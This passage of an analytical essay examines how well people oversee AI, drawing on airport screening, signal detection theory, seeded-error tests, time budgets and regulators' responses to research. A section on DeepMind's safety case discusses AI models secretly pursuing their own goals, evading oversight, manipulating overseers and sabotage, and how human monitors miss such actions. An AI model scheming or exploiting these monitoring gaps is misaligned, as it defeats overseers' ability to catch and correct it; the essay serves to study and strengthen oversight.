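The EU also limits how long screeners may review images without a break. Under the consolidated text of Implementing Regulation 2015/1998 (European Commission, 2023), people who screen cabin baggage "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images" and must then spend at least 10 minutes away from them. The limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (European Commission, 2026) amended many other parts of the regulation but not this limit.

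An inspector can check whether screeners keep to the 20-minute limit on viewing X-ray images, but the evidence for that limit is weak. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports that it did not come from research on X-ray images. An airport security expert told the researchers that people believe it came from laboratory studies of vigilance. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger had already tested the limit in a simulation for *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020). Professional screeners worked for 60 minutes, and the study found no drop in performance with or without breaks, although those without breaks reported more distress.

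In the 2023 study, 22 screeners at a real airport worked for up to an hour at a time over four months, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The two groups' average hit rates were almost identical, at 85.5 and 85.7 per cent. In the longer sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when screeners had to check many images per minute. An earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez had found the same pattern. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94 per cent to 92 after 20 minutes and 87 after 30, so they ended up missing about twice as many fakes as at the start.

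Buser and colleagues suggest allowing screening sessions of 30 to 40 minutes if other airports get similar results. Their screeners worked in a separate room and could stop when they felt tired, so sessions averaged 35 minutes. Results might be worse at a noisy checkpoint with fixed shifts. But the airport could find out whether the limit was too strict because it already had a record of what its screeners missed.

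The EU's baggage rules do well on the three questions. They set a number, airports keep records that show whether screeners meet it, and screeners have to stop after 20 minutes however alert they feel. A screener with a low hit rate is only given more training, but has to pass a test afterwards.

### Ability and caution

A hit rate alone is not enough, because a screener could catch every fake by rejecting every bag. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) use signal detection theory to analyse AI oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. In this theory, a person's ability to tell good cases from bad ones is separate from their readiness to reject.

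Suppose that every case gives the overseer some impression of how suspicious it is. Harmful cases look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the overseer rejects a case. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, sensitivity depends on the hit rate *h* and the false-alarm rate *f*:

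*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1.

An overseer might approve or reject 1,000 actions by an AI agent every day, two of them harmful. With a hit rate of 70 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the overseer catches 1.4 harmful actions a day on average and stops about 50 sound ones. Sensitivity is 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.2. The table shows what happens if the same overseer becomes more or less cautious without getting better at telling harmful actions from sound ones.

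| Sound actions rejected | Harmful actions caught | Catches a day | False alarms a day | Harmful actions missed in 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44% | 0.9 | 10 | 281 |
| 5% | 70% | 1.4 | 50 | 150 |
| 20% | 91% | 1.8 | 200 | 46 |

An order to be more careful can move an overseer down this table, where they catch more problems but also raise many more false alarms. To catch more problems without the extra false alarms, the overseer needs higher sensitivity, which usually means better information, more time or practice with feedback. Gaube and colleagues make a related distinction between whether the signs of a problem are visible in time and whether the overseer can recognise them. An employer who measures only the hit rate can't tell whether a new interface has made overseers better at recognising problems or only more willing to raise an alarm.

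Accuracy is an even worse measure. The overseer with the 70 per cent hit rate is right about 95 per cent of the time, while someone who approves everything is right 99.8 per cent of the time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that studies of AI advice usually report accuracy or agreement with the AI, which overlooks how the design of the advice shifts people's criterion. Subject expertise did not protect people from this effect.

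Someone also has to decide how cautious the overseer should be. In the middle row, a harmful action is about 3.4 times as likely as a sound one to look just suspicious enough to be rejected. But there are 499 sound actions for every harmful one, so about 148 of every 149 such borderline actions are sound. Rejecting them makes sense only if missing a harmful action is at least 148 times as bad as stopping a sound one. A regulator or employer can make that judgement about harm openly instead of leaving it to whoever is on shift.

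Neither figure explains why an overseer misses things. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things an effective overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. The paper counts attention as part of self-control, so an overseer lacks that control if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. On this view, a low hit rate in a monotonous job may be a fault in the job, even when the overseer is trying hard.

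### How many errors to plant

An AI company could run a seeded test, as the airports did, by slipping known errors into the overseer's normal work. It would mix fake harmful requests with the real ones and make sure nothing happened if the overseer approved them. The airport in the four-month study took a similar precaution by rescreening every bag that contained a fake.

The number of planted errors determines how low a miss rate the test can establish. An overseer who misses 5 per cent of errors has a 4.8 per cent chance of catching 59 in a row (0.95 to the power of 59), and one who misses more has a smaller chance. Catching all 59 therefore supports the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that an overseer's miss rate is below 5 per cent. A perfect score on 58 errors is not quite enough to support that claim, because an overseer who misses 5 per cent would achieve it 5.1 per cent of the time.

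| Miss rate to rule out | Planted errors needed if none missed | If one missed | If two missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Many good overseers would fail a short test that requires them to catch all 59 planted errors. Someone who misses only 1 per cent of errors has a 55 per cent chance of passing. That chance rises to 87 per cent if the test has 124 planted errors and allows two misses. The tester has to fix the size of the test and the number of allowed misses in advance, because adding cases until someone passes would make the result meaningless.

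A miss rate below 5 per cent may also be more than people can achieve. A screener with the 88 per cent hit rate found at one airport would catch all 59 about once in 1,900 attempts. If people can do no better, the regulator should require a system that stays safe when the overseer misses one error in eight.

Planted errors also help to estimate how many real errors an overseer misses, which nobody can learn from an approval rate. Suppose an overseer catches 70 per cent of the planted errors and, over 20 days, 28 real ones. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, there were about 40 real errors (28 ÷ 0.7), and the overseer missed about 12 of them.

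Seeded tests, which plant errors for an overseer to catch, suit work in which a case can wait and has an agreed right answer. Testers can't put a stationary car on a motorway, so rules for cars limit how long drivers look away. Nuclear regulators time crews in simulators. Fairness is difficult to test because the right answer isn't agreed. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether an overseer has to accept the provider's definition of fairness, and until someone settles that, a tester can't say which hiring decisions count as errors.

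### Checklists or tests

The EU's AI Act requires effective oversight without saying how to measure it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways an auditor could check, a checklist based on Article 14 and an experiment. In the experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and correctly override the system. The checklist items in this table paraphrase the paper's, and the tests illustrate what such an experiment could involve.

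| Requirement | Checklist item | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of automation bias | Someone has told the overseer about it | How often does the overseer accept planted wrong outputs? |
| Understanding of the system's limits | The overseer has had adequate training | Can the overseer pick out the cases it handles badly? |
| Ability to stop the system | There is a stop button | How many overseers press it before the harm occurs? |

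A checklist is cheap enough for small companies to use. But a company could tick all three boxes even if its overseers catch almost nothing. The list could also grow without end, since an auditor could keep adding items such as the overseer's skills or the length of shifts. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify whatever it had done as the best possible option.

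Experiments can measure how well overseers perform, but they take time, money and expertise. One result may not carry over to another workplace, and comparing several designs can take several studies. Langer and colleagues suggest combining experiments with checklists, for instance by adding an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. But a poor arrangement can clearly pass a checklist, and then no experiment would follow. It would be safer to require a provider to test how well people catch errors wherever its risk assessment assumes that they will. A checklist could be enough for the rest.

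### A time budget

An auditor can calculate whether the overseer has enough time, without running an experiment. This requires the number of cases that arrive, the minutes needed to review each one properly, and the minutes per hour a person can spend reviewing.

Suppose that the 1,000 requests arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, or 125 an hour, and that each takes two minutes to judge. That is 250 minutes of work every hour. If the employer adopts the airport pattern of 20 minutes on and 10 off, each overseer can review for 40 minutes an hour, so the job needs at least seven people. The 50 or so requests they reject each day also need a closer look. At 10 minutes each, these add more than eight hours of work a day, which raises the number of people needed to eight.

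A company that assigns one person to review the agent's requests leaves about 19 seconds for each. If the company can't hire more people, it has to slow the agent down, allow low-risk actions without approval, or find another safeguard. A time budget therefore leads to a change in the system when people can't keep up, as nuclear time margins do.

In four workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of answer the AI marked badly, or concentrating on borderline cases. Because the workshops explored how people experience the task, they can't show which method catches more errors.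 A test seeded with known marking errors could show this.

The example's figure of two minutes per case is the weak point of the budget, because a company that wants fewer overseers can claim that each case takes 30 seconds. The company can test the figure with planted errors by varying the pace and finding the point at which the hit rate starts to fall, as Meuter and Lacherez did when they compared screeners above and below 5.4 images a minute. The result may differ a lot between people. In the four-month airport study, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rates as workload, time at the screen and the other measured conditions combined. A budget based on the average person will therefore give many overseers too little time.

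### When a safety case relies on people

Some AI developers now publish safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, partly because it was not good enough at evading oversight. One premise was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause it.

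Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) object that the argument does not specify in operational terms what the oversight consists of. They also doubt the comparison with employees, because AI systems can act faster and on a larger scale, many copies can make the same mistake at once, and the systems may produce more than people can realistically review. They add that overseers are prone to automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure, and that the model's own outputs could manipulate them.

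The reviewers cite two accidents as counterexamples to the premise. In each, a single change got past ordinary controls without any stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The second example is weaker because the loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers use as a threshold for severe harm. Both accidents were mistakes, so they show that ordinary oversight can miss a disastrous change, but not how well it would detect deliberate sabotage.

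The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and did not know whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. Still, measurement could fill the gap they found. A developer could state how many of the model's actions people review each day, how long they have for each, what share of planted sabotage they catch and what happens to the rest. An outsider could then challenge each figure. The reviewers also want a safety case to state how long it remains valid and what would invalidate it.

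### Objections to measuring overseers

Planted errors change the work they are meant to measure, because people search differently when there is more to find. In the four-month airport study, about one image in 46 contained a fake threat. At that rate, an overseer with 1,000 requests a day would see 22 planted errors and two real ones, so errors would be about 12 times as common as usual. *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, by Buser and colleagues, reports that changing how common threats were in a simulation shifted the screeners' criterion for reporting one. An overseer who catches 91 per cent of errors during a test might therefore catch 70 per cent in an ordinary week.

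A company can reduce this problem by planting only two errors a day, though it will then need 30 working days to plant all 59. It can also compare how many requests the overseer rejects during the test and at other times, since a jump from 5 to 20 per cent would show that the test had made the overseer more cautious. Airports deal with the problem more simply by planting fakes all the time, so screeners are always working with the extra caution that the fakes produce.

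Results also go out of date, because a new version of an AI system may make different mistakes and experienced overseers leave. Langer and colleagues see no easy way to decide how often a company should repeat its tests. Planting errors continuously would show whether overseers were getting worse at catching familiar errors, but not how they handle types of error that nobody has thought to plant. Companies can add each newly discovered error to the library, but the measured hit rate will probably still be somewhat too high.

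Staff may reasonably dislike a job in which some cases are planted tests and a computer records how they do. Hiding individual results would avoid some resentment, but it would also discard useful information when people differ as much as the airport screeners did. It is fairer to look for problems with the job first. If the whole team's hit rate falls in the last hour of a shift, the employer should shorten the shift. Someone who struggles under conditions that suit the others should get training and another test, as baggage screeners do, before facing any more serious consequence. Feedback may also make the work more satisfying, since overseers otherwise seldom learn whether they were right.

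Finally, people can game any target. Overseers can raise their hit rate by rejecting more, which a regulator can counter by also requiring false-alarm rates. Companies can raise it by planting obvious errors, so the regulator could have an outside body choose the planted errors, keep them secret and base them on real failures. Overseers could also rate how realistic past examples looked, as the 51 baggage screeners did, so that the regulator would know how far to trust the score.

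## What persuades rule makers to accept a human limit?

A company that plants errors in its overseers' work can learn how many they miss, but that figure won't change a rule unless a regulator acts on it. Someone who wants a rule to account for a human limit has to convince the regulator that:

1. the limit exists;
2. effort, training and warnings will not remove it;
3. someone can write a workable rule around it.

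Regulators often accept the first point and stop there, as the FAA did with see-and-avoid and NHTSA did with distracted drivers.

The limits on pilots' hours, which followed a campaign by the families of the Colgan Air victims, show why the last point matters. In the summary of *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), the FAA recognised "the universality of factors that lead to fatigue", which makes it hard to argue that a good pilot can resist it. Yet the FAA dropped its proposal that airlines evaluate their crews for fatigue, describing this and another abandoned proposal as too costly or impractical. It kept the limits on hours, which are easier to check.

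### How officials respond to research

Some of the best evidence that research can change what governments do comes from two experiments that Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran with a national association of municipalities in Brazil, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). In the first, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States in order to learn what a real study had found. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, and more for larger studies. Officials who saw a result generally moved their estimates towards it, but about a quarter didn't change theirs.

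The second experiment involved 1,818 mayors at a convention. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about studies in which reminder letters had made people more likely to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32 per cent of the municipalities whose mayors had not been invited were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the figure by 10 percentage points. Of the invited mayors, 37.9 per cent came, so if the invitation made no difference to the others, it raised the figure by about four points among all those invited (0.379 × 10).

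Reminder letters are cheap and easy to send, and a mayor can adopt them while still relying on people's diligence. The session also told mayors that the letters existed, and Hjort and colleagues accept that recommending them without any research might have worked as well. The result is encouraging for an advocate with a simple remedy, but it is much weaker evidence about a rule that would slow an airport down or double the number of people a company employs to review its AI.

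Officials may also believe a finding without giving it much weight. In Toma and Bell's *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (2022), US federal employees read about six hypothetical programmes and stated the most they would pay for each. The descriptions varied in how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it achieved the final goal or only a step towards it. The study had 192 participants from 22 agencies, according to the government's summary, the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*.

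If the employees had valued programmes in proportion to their impact, the elasticity (the percentage change in value for each 1 per cent change in impact) would have been 1. It was 0.33, so they valued a programme with twice the impact only about 26 per cent more. When two similar programmes appeared side by side, the elasticity rose to 0.59, and doubling a programme's impact added about 51 per cent to its value. A calculator that converted costs into an annual cost per person raised the elasticity from 0.33 to 0.53. The calculator used only figures that the employees already had, so part of the problem was probably that the judgement was hard.

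A regulator choosing between a training course and a redesign could use the same help. Suppose the training costs €20,000 a year and prevents 10 missed errors, while the redesign costs €120,000 a year and prevents 80. The redesign costs less for each error prevented, €1,500 compared with €2,000 for the training, even though it looks expensive when considered by itself.

The size of an effect seems to impress officials much more than the quality of the evidence for it. In November 2025, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos showed 1,713 US local government employees pairs of imaginary programmes and asked which, if either, they would recommend (*What policymakers want*, 2026). The table shows how much each feature raised the chance of a recommendation.

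| Feature of the programme or its evaluation | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A large effect instead of none | 28 |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | 8.9 |
| Low instead of high cost | 5.7 |
| Fits existing processes | 5.4 |
| A statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 |
| 5,000 people in the study instead of 20 | 3.2 |
| A randomised experiment instead of a focus group | 2.2 (not significant) |

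The employees also rated a study's methods as sounder when its effect was large, even though nothing else about the study had changed. The Brazilian officials did care about sample size, perhaps because they were given only two facts about each study, while the American tables covered 15. Only 0.7 per cent of the people Spohn and colleagues contacted took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in research.

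An advocate could exploit these habits. Large effects were over 10 points more persuasive when stated as percentage changes than as percentage points. When busy baggage screeners' hit rate fell from 94 to 87 per cent, their miss rate rose from 6 to 13 per cent, which can be described as a rise of seven percentage points or as more than doubling. A fair briefing gives both descriptions. Relying on a dramatic result from a weak study is riskier than choosing the more persuasive description, because a company that opposes the rule will examine the methods even if the official didn't.

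None of these experiments concerned AI or the limits of attention. They mostly examined whether officials believe in a benefit and want it, and none tested whether officials can be talked out of the idea that people should simply try harder.

### How crash reports affect blame and remedies

How people describe an accident can influence that idea. In *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?*, Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019) gave 999 people one of three versions of a news story about a pedestrian's death. The first resembled ordinary reporting and described an "accident" in which a car struck a pedestrian in dark clothing. The second called it a crash and focused its sentences on the driver. The third also described the increase in pedestrian deaths and the road's fast traffic and few streetlights.

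The second version shifted blame from the pedestrian to the driver but made no difference to support for changing the road, which was 85.3 per cent among readers of the first version and 85.2 per cent among readers of the second, according to Gizmodo. Reading about the road and the other deaths raised support to 93.4 per cent. It also led readers to put more of the blame on the road itself, according to *Research*, a Rutgers University news item (Hannigan, 2021).

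von Schneidemesser and Caviola (2025), in *Language Matters*, repeated the experiment with 1,537 people in Germany.

| | Ordinary report | Focus on the driver | Focus on the driver, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility assigned to the pedestrian | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Responsibility assigned to the driver | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Responsibility assigned to anything else | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
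| Support a campaign on how to cross safely | 52.5% | 56.5% | 47.6% |
| Support redesigning the street | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |
| Consider jail appropriate for the driver | 13.1% | 14.4% | 21.4% |

The rise in support for redesign was not statistically significant, so the German study only partly confirms the American one. Context did reduce support for the campaign, the remedy that relies on pedestrians' diligence, but it also made readers more willing to jail the driver. The third German version both left out a statement that the driver had overlooked the pedestrian and mentioned frequent speeding on that road, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

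An investigator reporting on an AI overseer's mistake could include similar context, such as how many cases the overseer had handled that day and how often other people miss the same kind of mistake. A reminder to be careful would then probably seem a less adequate response. The context may not protect the overseer from blame, however. The experiments also tested members of the public, not regulators.

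### Comparing tiredness with drunkenness

Most people accept that a drunk person shouldn't drive, however careful that person promises to be. Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, compared sleep loss with alcohol and found that moderate fatigue impaired performance more than the legal limit of alcohol did. The comparison helps people understand an unfamiliar limit through one they already accept. It also helps with the harder point that effort doesn't remove the limit, because a tired driver's promise to concentrate starts to sound like a drunk driver's promise to be careful.

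*Development of measures of fatigue* (Williamson, Feyer and colleagues, 2000), a study published by the Australian government, compared fatigue with alcohol because the law and the public had already accepted limits for alcohol.

1. Twenty long-haul lorry drivers and 19 other people took eight tests after doses of alcohol that brought them up to a blood alcohol level of 0.1 per cent.
2. The same people took the tests repeatedly while staying awake for 28 hours.
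3. The researchers found the number of hours awake at which people did as badly as they had at each level of alcohol.

On most tests, people who had been awake for 17 to 19 hours performed about as well as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent, the Australian driving limit. Mackworth's clock test was among the most sensitive to both sleep loss and alcohol. But sleep loss had no effect on tests of visual search and logical reasoning, which alcohol did impair, so being tired does not have all the same effects as being drunk. The study also did not establish how closely the test results correspond to crash risk.

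The comparison did reach the law in one place, New Jersey, where "Maggie's Law" of 2003 allows prosecutors to charge a driver who causes a fatal crash after at least 24 hours awake. *How Tired is Too Tired to Drive?* (Sprajcer, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) traces the law to evidence that equated 24 hours awake with a blood alcohol level of 0.10 per cent. But the law is named after a young woman killed by a driver who had not slept, and public anger over her death may have mattered as much as the science.

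Maggie's Law sets a threshold of 24 hours without sleep but still relies on drivers to be diligent. It punishes a tired driver after a crash and doesn't change the car, the road or the working hours that kept the driver awake. The threshold is also lenient, since people become impaired well before 24 hours, and by then their impairment is comparable to a blood alcohol level of 0.10 per cent, twice the Australian limit.

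Sprajcer and colleagues reviewed 61 studies and found that drivers who had slept five hours or less were about twice as likely to crash as well-rested drivers. They proposed a legal minimum for sleep and complained that drivers still got only "general exhortation campaigns". They conceded in The Conversation in 2023, 26 years after Dawson and Reid's paper, that Australia might be "a little while off" such a law.

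Comparing lack of sleep with alcohol is good at persuading people that the limit exists, but it hasn't made the limit easy to enforce. The police can measure alcohol at the roadside but not sleep. *Leveraging the Metabolic Fingerprint of Sleep Deprivation and Sleep Restriction* (2026) reports progress towards a saliva test, but its models are experimental and were developed with healthy men on regular schedules. Experts also disagree about the threshold, and the paper cites a committee that agreed only that two hours of sleep or less makes someone unfit to drive. Airlines can use duty rosters to enforce limits for pilots, and an AI company could use its records of how many cases each overseer reviewed to enforce a limit on workload.

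### Experts inside the process

Advocates can also join the bodies that write the rules. The UN has two forums for road vehicles, one that writes technical regulations for cars and one that deals with drivers and traffic law. In a 2020 presentation, *Human Factors in International Regulations of Automated Driving Systems*, Carsten described the first as made up mainly of vehicle engineers and the second mainly of lawyers. The two hardly interacted, and Carsten found human factors expertise "lacking" in both.

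Carsten chairs HF-IRADS, a group formed to fill this gap. It works through the International Ergonomics Association, which has official standing at the UN body that hosts the forums. Burns (2022) reports in *IEA Technical Committee Update* that the group's steering committee had seven members from five countries by the end of 2022.

*Human Factors Challenges of Remote Support and Control* (2020), one of HF-IRADS's first papers, dealt with people who help or drive automated cars from a distance. The group concluded that regulators shouldn't assume a remote operator is a viable backup when the automation runs into trouble. It wanted a separate safety case for each use, and saw a lack of evidence that anyone could safely drive remotely on public roads.

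Someone who attends the meetings can correct a misunderstanding that a written submission can't. When the UN secretariat told the engineers' working party about the HF-IRADS paper in September 2020, the official record described remote operation as "stated to be a viable backup solution". That may have meant that others said so, but a reader could easily take it as the group's own view. In February 2021 the group's expert presented the paper in person, and the record gave the group's conclusion correctly.

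The group later submitted a set of design principles, HF-IRADS's *Human Factors Principles to Guide the Design, Standards and Policies* (2022). In 2024 it gave a presentation on how drivers know what a system can do at a UN workshop on driver assistance, according to *Human Factors in International Regulations for Automated Driving Systems*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks such documents. These submissions show that the group has access to rule makers, but not that it has changed a rule. In June 2020, three months before it received the paper on remote operation, the engineers' forum adopted UN Regulation 157, which requires a car to stop safely if its driver doesn't take over. Engineers can evidently write a rule that accounts for a human limit without much help, at least when the car has to handle the driver's failure.

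### Ratings, trials and the AI Act

A published rating can set a limit before any law does. Euro NCAP, for example, gives its top rating only to cars that detect repeated short glances away from the road, which no US rule requires. Such a rating shows that a laboratory can run the test, which removes one common objection to a rule. It is harder to establish whether ratings also make legislators more likely to adopt a rule, because the same research and accidents influence both ratings and laws.

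While the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine recommended that the checks on high-risk systems include randomised trials of whether and how people could oversee each system successfully. It argued that nobody should use a system in its current form if overseers could not prevent its biases. The article drew on an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's bad recommendations, even after an explanation of how it worked and several rounds of practice.

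Article 14 as adopted requires effective oversight but doesn't require such a trial. It names automation bias, so lawmakers accepted that the limit exists. But they didn't fully accept that knowing about the bias doesn't remove it, and they left others to write a workable rule. Colorado instead made employers prove that a person's review was independent.

Timing may have played a part. In March 2024, the EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* described the results of the Commission's experiment on hiring and lending, but negotiators had already agreed on the text of the Act in December 2023. After that, the evidence could influence only the guidance and technical standards that explain how to comply.

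Some EU guidance, including the European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 paper, uses this research, but that paper isn't binding. The standards matter more because they could define "effective" oversight for providers. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the standards bodies had published nothing on this point by July 2025.

A standard would put the research to use if it set a maximum workload, required a test with planted errors, or specified what a provider must change when overseers miss too many errors. Merely citing the research would achieve little. The EU already has rules of this sort for airport baggage screeners, so it has no general objection to setting numerical requirements for human attention.

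### Making the claim precise

"People cannot oversee AI" is a poor claim to take to a regulator because it is easy to refute. The reviewer who refused an AI agent's malicious code in July 2026 was overseeing AI. The Parliament Magazine article itself mentions child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice. The claim that people always defer to machines is also contradicted by the Commission's experiment, where they often didn't. A company could even argue that there is no point in paying for oversight if it is impossible.

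A stronger claim specifies the task, the pace, the length of the session, the errors missed, a remedy that failed and the rule that should follow. Suppose a company tests people who approve or reject requests from an AI coding agent. It plants 240 harmful requests among the 4,800 that each of three groups reviews, and everyone works for four hours. These figures are invented, but a company could collect real ones in the same way.

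| Group | Requests per person per hour | Planted requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 reviewers with ordinary instructions | 120 | 72 (30%) |
| 10 reviewers with an hour's training on automation bias | 120 | 67 (28%) |
| 20 reviewers with ordinary instructions | 60 | 24 (10%) |

The advocate could then write:

> Reviewers who judge 120 of this agent's requests an hour for four hours miss about 30 per cent of the harmful ones. After an hour's training, they still miss more than 20 per cent. At 60 requests an hour, they miss about 10 per cent. A company should therefore not count a reviewer as a safeguard if they judge more than 60 requests an hour, and should block any kind of action that would be unacceptable if one harmful request in ten got through.

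The wording about training is deliberately cautious. The trained group had 67 misses out of 240, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 22 to 34 per cent and so supports "more than 20 per cent". The data don't establish that training makes no difference, because they are compatible with a reduction of up to about 10 percentage points. Both ranges should be wider, since 10 reviewers may differ a lot from one another and a few poor ones could account for many of the misses.

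The claim covers only one kind of work, so an advocate who applied it to radiologists would be guessing. The EU's 20-minute limit for baggage screeners is reportedly based on laboratory research and may be stricter than airports need. If a company finds that a strict limit was unnecessary, it will have a good argument against the next limit.

The claim about the coding agent would be refuted if other reviewers missed few harmful requests at the same pace, or if a better training course cut misses to 10 per cent without slowing anyone. It would also be refuted if the slower group caught more only because it rejected more requests of every kind, which the company could check by comparing false-alarm rates. If halving the pace made no difference elsewhere, people would still be missing harmful requests, but the proposed limit would be the wrong remedy.
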